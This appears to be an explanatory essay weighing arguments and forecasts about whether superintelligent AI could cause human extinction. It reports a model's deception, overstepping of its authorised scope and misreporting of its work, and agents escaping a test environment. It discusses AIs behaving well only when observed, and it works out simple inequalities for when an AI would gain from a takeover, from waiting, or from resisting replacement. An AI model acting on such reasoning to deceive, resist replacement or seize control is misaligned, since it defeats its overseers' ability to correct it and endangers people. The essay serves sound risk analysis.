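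People also disagree about superintelligence. AI Futures sees no reason why human ability should be the limit in forecasting or persuasion. Forecasting has improved since the 1980s because people identified the most talented forecasters and combined their predictions, so anyone who had declared a limit earlier would have been wrong. The same reader objected that athletes also keep breaking records, but by ever smaller margins. He suggested that a better argument would be that AI depends on things such as the number of transistors in a building, whose limits may be much further away than those of muscles or brains.

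On control, the group agrees that monitoring is valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would contain a far more capable adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the true risk might be zero. AI Futures replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also rest on judgement, and that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were safe. It adds that even a danger 50 years away could need decades of preparation.

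Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their case that AI is a normal technology. Competition could push armed forces to adopt AI faster than hospitals do, so evidence from hospitals may be a poor guide to the most dangerous uses. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects more generally that the effects of AI may well be gradual at first but won't necessarily stay gradual.

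The two camps have since come to agree on a good deal. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect today's kind of AI to change the economy gradually, but even the best-known defenders of this argument don't rely on it to contain a strong AGI that arrives soon.

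## Would a superintelligent AI turn on people, and could it kill them all?

Someone who expects a superintelligence within decades can still doubt that it would harm people, or that it could kill them all if it tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), have made the best-known attempt to remove both doubts. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls a post from April Fool's Day that year that announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy, because humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

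### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mean their title literally, but with a condition. As the sympathetic essay *Book review* spells it out, they are talking about a superintelligence that someone builds under roughly present conditions, with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. In outline, the argument is:

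1. AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and if nobody stops them, they will probably succeed.
2. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers what it will pursue.
3. A superintelligence made this way will end up with goals that nobody chose, and those goals won't include our welfare.
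4. It could achieve almost any such goals better with more energy and materials, and without people who might interfere.
5. In a conflict, it would beat humanity.
6. So if anyone builds one, everyone dies.

The book adds that nobody could learn from a failure. Engineers usually improve a design after it breaks, but methods that had worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity.

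*The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) states the second premise more briefly: people can only grow and shape AIs, "and hope the shaping holds". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used human evolution as an analogy to explain why it might not hold. People evolved a taste for sugar and sex because it helped their ancestors leave more descendants. Sweeteners and contraception now let people satisfy those desires without the results that natural selection favoured. Similarly, rewarding an AI for helpful answers might produce a system that wants something that merely coincided with helpful answers during training.

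This is a good reason to doubt that developers get exactly what they reward, but evolution is not the only precedent. Dog breeders selected for friendliness and mostly got friendly dogs. They could see what they had produced and choose again, as AI developers can when they test a model and retrain it. But no dog ever understood that a breeder was testing it. An AI system that did understand might behave well during the test, whatever its goals. The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether developers can tell a system with good goals from one that only behaves well under observation.

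### Why most goals make resources useful

The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it by staying in operation and acquiring resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates how this leads to conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if their projects need the same limited supply of energy, the two people are rivals.

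The psychologist Steven Pinker, who separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), has long argued that intelligence is only the ability to reach goals. Humans also desire to dominate rivals because we evolved by competing, he says, but a machine need not have that desire. He is right about this, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire to dominate. Soares argues that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. People have wiped out many species this way by clearing land, usually without wishing them any harm.

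Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a different objection, that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares count the ability to steer the world towards chosen outcomes as part of intelligence, so a superintelligence is by definition very good at steering. The objection is fair up to a point, since a system could be superb at answering questions without steering anything. But AI companies are building agents because customers pay for outcomes, so we can expect systems that steer the world whether or not we count that ability as intelligence.

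Instrumental convergence shows that resources are useful, not that seizing them is the best plan. Grace points out that control of the universe would help her find romance, if she could have it for free, but it is so expensive that the idea is laughable. A simple comparison shows when it stops being laughable. Let *w* be the share of its goal that an AI can achieve while obeying people, and let *p* be the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds. If success achieves the whole goal and failure achieves none of it, a takeover is worthwhile only if

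*p* > *w*

An AI that wants to run one shop well might achieve 95% of its goal lawfully, so turning on people would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 95%. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible might lawfully get only a millionth of what the planet could supply, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be more than enough. The argument is much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones. But *w*, the share of its goal an AI can achieve lawfully, also falls close to zero if people are about to replace it with an AI that has other goals, so even the AI running the shop might then have a reason to resist.

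### Grace's objections about motive

Grace argues that the forces that make AIs pursue goals may not make them pursue goals ruthlessly. A completely ruthless system would always do whatever best serves a fixed goal. At the other extreme is a household robot that works by a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for strange new ways to do so or try to become more single-minded. If ruthless systems are hard to use without nasty surprises, customers have a reason to prefer something closer to the robot, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

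Part of this objection is out of date. In 2022 Grace described a future in which demand could be mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents that work towards a result for hours. But she also imagined AIs that make strategic plans and forecasts while behaving only "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", with no wish to remake the world for Walmart's sake. This remains possible, and it describes most of what agents do today. A reader replied that competition would favour an AI told to be the best possible investor over one told to behave like a human investor. There is pressure towards both kinds of AI, and nobody has measured which pressure is stronger.

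Her next objection is that small errors in an AI's values may not be lethal. People's values differ, even after a lot of reflection, and most of us don't consider it a disaster that other people will help shape the future. So a range of values is acceptable, and an AI's values only have to fall within it. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If someone left boredom out of a list of human values, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. People may leave out a whole feature when they write a list from memory, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes.

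The comparison works well against the old worry that programmers would have to write down everything people care about. It works less well against the third premise, because we can see at a glance whether a face has a nose, but checking what a system values is much harder. A system could also understand people's values without sharing them, as a fraudster understands what a victim wants. Grace acknowledges the most serious version of this problem, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and learning human values more accurately would not help.

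She also doubts that many AIs would care about the distant future. A player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies have little reason to train an AI to do it. I think this is her best objection about motive. Developers are deliberately making agents capable of longer tasks, but an agent could do a year-long task well without caring what happens afterwards.

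Finally, Grace observes that a very similar argument would prove that corporations will destroy us, since they pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do things no individual can. One could object that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and who need air and food. She replies that the argument about AI must then include this difference. I think it can, because a company run entirely by AIs would lack that protection. The comparison makes such a company look more worrying than a very clever program that still needs human staff.

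In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point. They argue that existing work addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them, and that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace herself considers the risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

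### What recent models have shown

Evidence from real systems helps show whether developers get the behaviour they train for, though it can't settle what a superintelligence would want. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who heads the company's safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

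Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. It was thus meant to need less supervision, but it had become less reliable at staying within scope and reporting accurately, which matter most when nobody is supervising.

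Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can cite this as a small example of their second and third premises. A leading company had strong commercial reasons to train an honest model, accidentally trained a deceptive one, and found out only by testing it. Sceptics can reply that the tests worked and that OpenAI gave up a planned release because of them. The faults OpenAI named also concern how the model did its assigned work, and a model can cut corners and hide it without plotting against humanity. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan likewise rejects the predictions of doom but accepts that AI carries real risks.

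Both sides are partly right. The findings are strong evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but much weaker evidence that it gives an AI an open-ended goal of its own. A model that consistently abandoned its assigned task, in many settings, to acquire resources that no task required would be much better evidence for the third premise than a model that lies about having finished its work.

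The success of the tests is only limited comfort, because they help only as long as people can recognise bad behaviour and withdraw the model. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about a system whose bad behaviour people could not recognise and which they could not withdraw. A record of catching weaker systems is little evidence of whether anyone would catch that one.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

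Suppose a superintelligence did want to get rid of people. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments we live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. This is much harder than destroying a civilisation. Forecasting studies usually count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, all but about one in 1.6 million would have to die.

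Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined in 2025 whether AI could do this. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. It asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. It studied three pathways:

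| Pathway | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive and could rebuild |
| Pandemic | A plausible extinction threat, but communities that isolated themselves would be a major obstacle |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would not cause extinction, but a deliberate and far more extreme warming could |

Isolated communities matter so much because, according to Vermeer, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people, which would be far worse than anything in recorded history, would leave more than 800,000 alive.

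The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that it was not impossible. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It adopts the objective of causing extinction.
- It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without people to support it, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed.

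The team expects the attempt to fail if any of the four is missing. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

The first condition is the easiest to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could cause extinction without aiming for it, because an expanding machine industry could take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. RAND's pathways are all ways of killing people, and none covers this loss of resources. The third condition also matters less if people willingly give an AI control, since the AI would then have little to hide.

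The fourth condition is much harder to get around. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would not survive killing everyone, so it would have a strong reason to keep a great many people alive until machines could do that work. Growth in industry that runs without human workers would therefore be an important and visible warning sign.

### Does motive plus superintelligence add up to annihilation?

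Two days after Coxon's resignation went viral, Gary Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to human extinction. He had never seen anyone who predicts doom explain this with any sophistication, and he thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He also doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon. He nevertheless defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought the post revealed a great deal about how people at the AI companies think.

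Marcus considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. When the book came out, he advised readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In an earlier essay, he had pointed out that people are resourceful and live all over the globe, and that Covid, though terrible, killed only about one person in a thousand.

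Gary Marcus is still worried about AI. In October he warned that it would lead to deaths and that letting companies regulate themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post, in which he said that he disagreed with Coxon "around timing". Josh Marshall, who wrote the article, agrees that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect extinction to come from.

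When asked for details of how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would win as easily as the best chess programs beat the best players. A person playing such a program can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. Anyone who could describe the program's winning plan in advance would be as good at chess as the program.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, replies that the physical world, unlike a chessboard, would slow down even a very clever planner. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated worldwide attack would require preparations that somebody would probably notice. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, also notes that extinction scenarios often devote tens of thousands of words to how an AI becomes misaligned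 and superintelligent, but only two or three vague paragraphs to how it kills everyone. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

Chess players start with equal pieces, so the chess analogy leaves out differences in starting resources. Even the best program loses to a strong human if it starts with too few pieces. Grace distinguishes the idea that whoever has more control now will have still more later from the idea that whoever is more intelligent will end up with more control, and she knows of no good reason to believe the second. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help, and an AI might start with none of them. She adds that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. Humans are also vastly more intelligent than rats,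 but have failed to get rid of them in most cities.

Grace's other reason for doubt is that human power comes mostly from large numbers of people who share what they know. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect one AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society.

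This is a good argument against a lone genius in a computer, but companies can copy software. If they had enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a capable AI, the copies could divide the work as the Manhattan Project's staff did, and they might coordinate better. Grace thinks AIs are probably at least as well placed as people to gather knowledge and work together. Physical work would still be a bottleneck, since the project's 100,000 people also had to build factories. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, the outcome depends on what people let the copies control.

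Kaveh and Marcus have shown that nobody should be confident of extinction by 2030. Their arguments are weaker over longer periods, because a machine industry that nobody could build in secret in three years might be an ordinary, government-subsidised part of the economy in thirty.

### An AI that doesn't have to hurry

Most replies to those who doubt that AI would have the means to kill everyone start from that last point. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI might need far less violence to take control than to cause extinction, and once in control it could cause extinction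 by any means and over any length of time. It might even take control without violence, by manipulating public opinion or paying people to work for it.

The Dutch example supports only the first half of this. The Netherlands lost control quickly but regained its independence five years later because it had allies abroad. Humanity would have no allies outside Earth, though it might have advantages the Dutch lacked, such as an opponent that still depended on it for electricity. One reader also complained that the reply gave no concrete example of how an AI would cause human extinction, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The complaint is reasonable, though a public essay is a poor place for a detailed plan.

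How long an AI would wait depends on how secure its position is. Suppose it would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict today and a 95% chance in ten years, and that each year there is a chance *h* that people discover its intentions or replace it. Waiting ten years is better than acting now only if

0.95 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰ > 0.60

which requires *h* to be below about 4.5% a year. Companies currently replace their leading models every few months, so no single model could count on lasting that long. Patience makes sense for such a model only if it expects its successors to share its goals. Otherwise it would have to act early, while it was still weak, and people would probably see the attempt fail. Frequent replacement is therefore some protection, provided that each new model doesn't inherit its predecessor's faults. It would be much less protection once AIs did most of the work of training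 their successors.

An AI could also gain power legally, a route Grace includes in her outline of the standard case. AIs that are better than people at business and planning might slowly acquire most of the world's resources. Grace sees a large obstacle in the fact that the income from an AI's work normally goes to its owner. An AI that receives no wages, can't hold property and can't vote would struggle to accumulate anything. She also expects people to be reluctant to give important jobs to systems whose values they can't check.

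These obstacles are real but depend on choices that people could reverse. An owner who lets an AI manage a fortune has given it much of the power that goes with the money, even if the account stays in the owner's name. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may face similar pressure from its rivals. Even without an attack, people could hand over one decision after another because the AI was better at making each one, until they could no longer run the economy without it or understand the economy well enough to take back control.

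Gradual displacement fits what we know about technology better than a sudden massacre does, but it also gives people more time to respond. They could notice what was happening, limit what AIs may own, and keep human staff able to take over. So even if an AI could wait, waiting might not be safe for it.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Yudkowsky and Soares predict loss of control as the default outcome of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Extinction would be a further step, and several of the sceptics' best arguments apply only to that step. People in remote places who survived a pandemic might have no say in what happened next. Eight billion people living comfortably under an AI they could never replace would also have lost control permanently. RAND's findings about survivors suggest that extinction is less likely,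 but they have almost no bearing on whether people would lose control.

Other objections count against both takeover and extinction. If AIs have only limited goals, they have little reason to take control. If intelligence can't easily overcome a lack of money, allies and machinery, they may be unable to take control. Doubts about whether anyone could kill the last survivors should lower only estimates of the chance that every human dies, such as Hubinger's, and not estimates of the chance of a takeover.

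Whether people would survive a takeover depends on how much the AI cared about them and how much it would have to give up to spare them. In the long run, that could be very little. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Even a slight concern for people might be enough. But an AI that didn't care about people at all might not make even that small sacrifice, just as rich people don't give away every sum they wouldn't miss. The danger would also be greater early on, when Earth was still the AI's only source of materials and people could still build a rival to it.

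In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes extinction from existential catastrophe, which is roughly the loss of most of the value the future could have had. She argues that if AI replaced humanity as the dominant species, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI had the morally relevant properties that make humans special. Someone who accepts this could regard human extinction as less bad than most people do. If people survived for millions of years but an AI prevented them from ever shaping their own future, that could also be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI killed nobody.

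## How likely do forecasters think extinction is, and how good is their record?

Arguments about an AI's motives and means can show that extinction is possible, but not how likely it is. The most thorough attempt to estimate the probability was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other possible sources of disaster.

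### The tournament of 2022

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Superforecasters and experts first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online with others of the same type. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this.

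Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Reciprocal scoring encourages people to take the task seriously, but it rewards them for predicting the crowd's forecast even when that forecast is wrong.

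The medians for AI, as Rose Hadshar reports them, are below. Only about 30 of the experts were AI experts who answered these questions.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
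| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', but far below Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%. Dividing medians is crude, but these ratios suggest both groups think that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of it killing almost everyone. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' ratio is about 2%. The groups disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, so their views on how hard it would be to kill the last survivors explain little of the gap between their extinction forecasts.

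Doubts about whether AGI will arrive don't explain most of it either. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI existed by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that would change the world as much. Among those who answered, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts.

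### Why debate changed so few minds

The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, yet few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

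The first of these findings also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more powerful would make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. The second finding is harder to explain that way.

Participants often blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

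Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the two sides stayed apart because they had too little contact, a smaller and more intensive debate should have brought them closer together.

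### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

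By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, but the estimates had barely converged. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

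Despite these different estimates, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

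They also disagreed about catastrophes that many people would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. As in the tournament, the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, so the groups' differing trust in theory may not reflect temperament. Another replied that long arguments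 about the future are usually wrong, and that a long argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to persuade people with a good predictive record. That reply is reasonable if those people's record covers questions of this kind, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

### Which events would have changed their minds?

Participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their estimates if they happened by 2030. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. It slightly simplifies the wording of questions whose exact terms matter.

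| Event by 2030 | Chance (sceptics) | Chance (concerned) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
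| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The METR question was the best they found for bringing the two sides together, but its resolution should on average narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The effect is small partly because the sceptics were so confident. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because then their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

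Each side would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If leading alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' estimate wouldn't change.

These conditional answers can change a lot when participants spend longer on them. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed people, the second deadlier than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The lower figure was below their estimate without any incidents. Perhaps some had realised that early disasters might frighten governments into acting.

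Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but AI has clearly solved novel mathematics problems. Neither group had expected this to change its estimate of the risk much. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group said they would be slightly less worried if it happened. Both groups answered quickly and before anyone had seen such results, so they might react differently now. Still, their forecasts give little reason to treat the mathematics results of 2026 as strong evidence of danger.

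The METR question is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in 2026, but the question requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models could replicate, gather resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, focuses on a related but narrower risk, that of agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company.

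Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but the company didn't name power-seeking among the model's faults, and it didn't destroy the model.

Another crux was how well AI itself can forecast. The institute has since announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024 with models that keep improving. The objection is fair, and a new contest in which both answer the same questions at the same time would settle whether the models match superforecasters.

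### How accurate were the short-term forecasts?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Even the best and worst of the participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On AI, however, both groups had expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

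| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

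The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

The experts did better on all four. These results aren't independent pieces of evidence, because the same general progress in language models produced all of them. If they count as only one piece, the odds are about three to one in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which would be right if the results were independent, gives about 65 to one. The experts therefore deserve somewhat more trust on the pace of AI, but these results don't test their views about what a powerful AI would do.

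Experts also expected too much from climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' greater optimism about new technology therefore made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate, which may be one reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

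In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts helped a great deal, but even the medians didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some support to people who forecast AI capabilities by extending trends, but the method can't be applied to human extinction, which has no past trend.

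Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress outside this tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated it again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts did so by even more. Neither group has been consistently more accurate, but both have repeatedly underestimated progress.

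### What can a short-term record show about 2100?

The most accurate forecasters disagree about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including AI.

The fifth of participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. But the group contained only five AI experts, and superforecasters may have done well on this measure because they are a small community whose members know each other's opinions. Predicting other people's forecasts is also a different skill from predicting what will happen by 2100.

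Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long and concerns an event with no precedent.

Even waiting until 2100 might not settle who was right. If humanity survives, the result would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to one, because they gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. If AI does cause extinction, the result would favour the experts by eight to one, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

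The errors about AI progress should still change the superforecasters' estimate. Their own conditional answers imply that someone who now considered AGI by 2070 certain would move from about 0.2% to 1%, still below the experts' 3%. The correction might need to be larger, since AGI in 2030 would leave less time to prepare and more years for something to go wrong than AGI in 2069. But most of the gap between the groups comes from beliefs about danger that the benchmark results didn't test.

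### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The institute now surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Several of the panel's early forecasts about AI progress have already proved too low.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so the forecast failed on a very small test.

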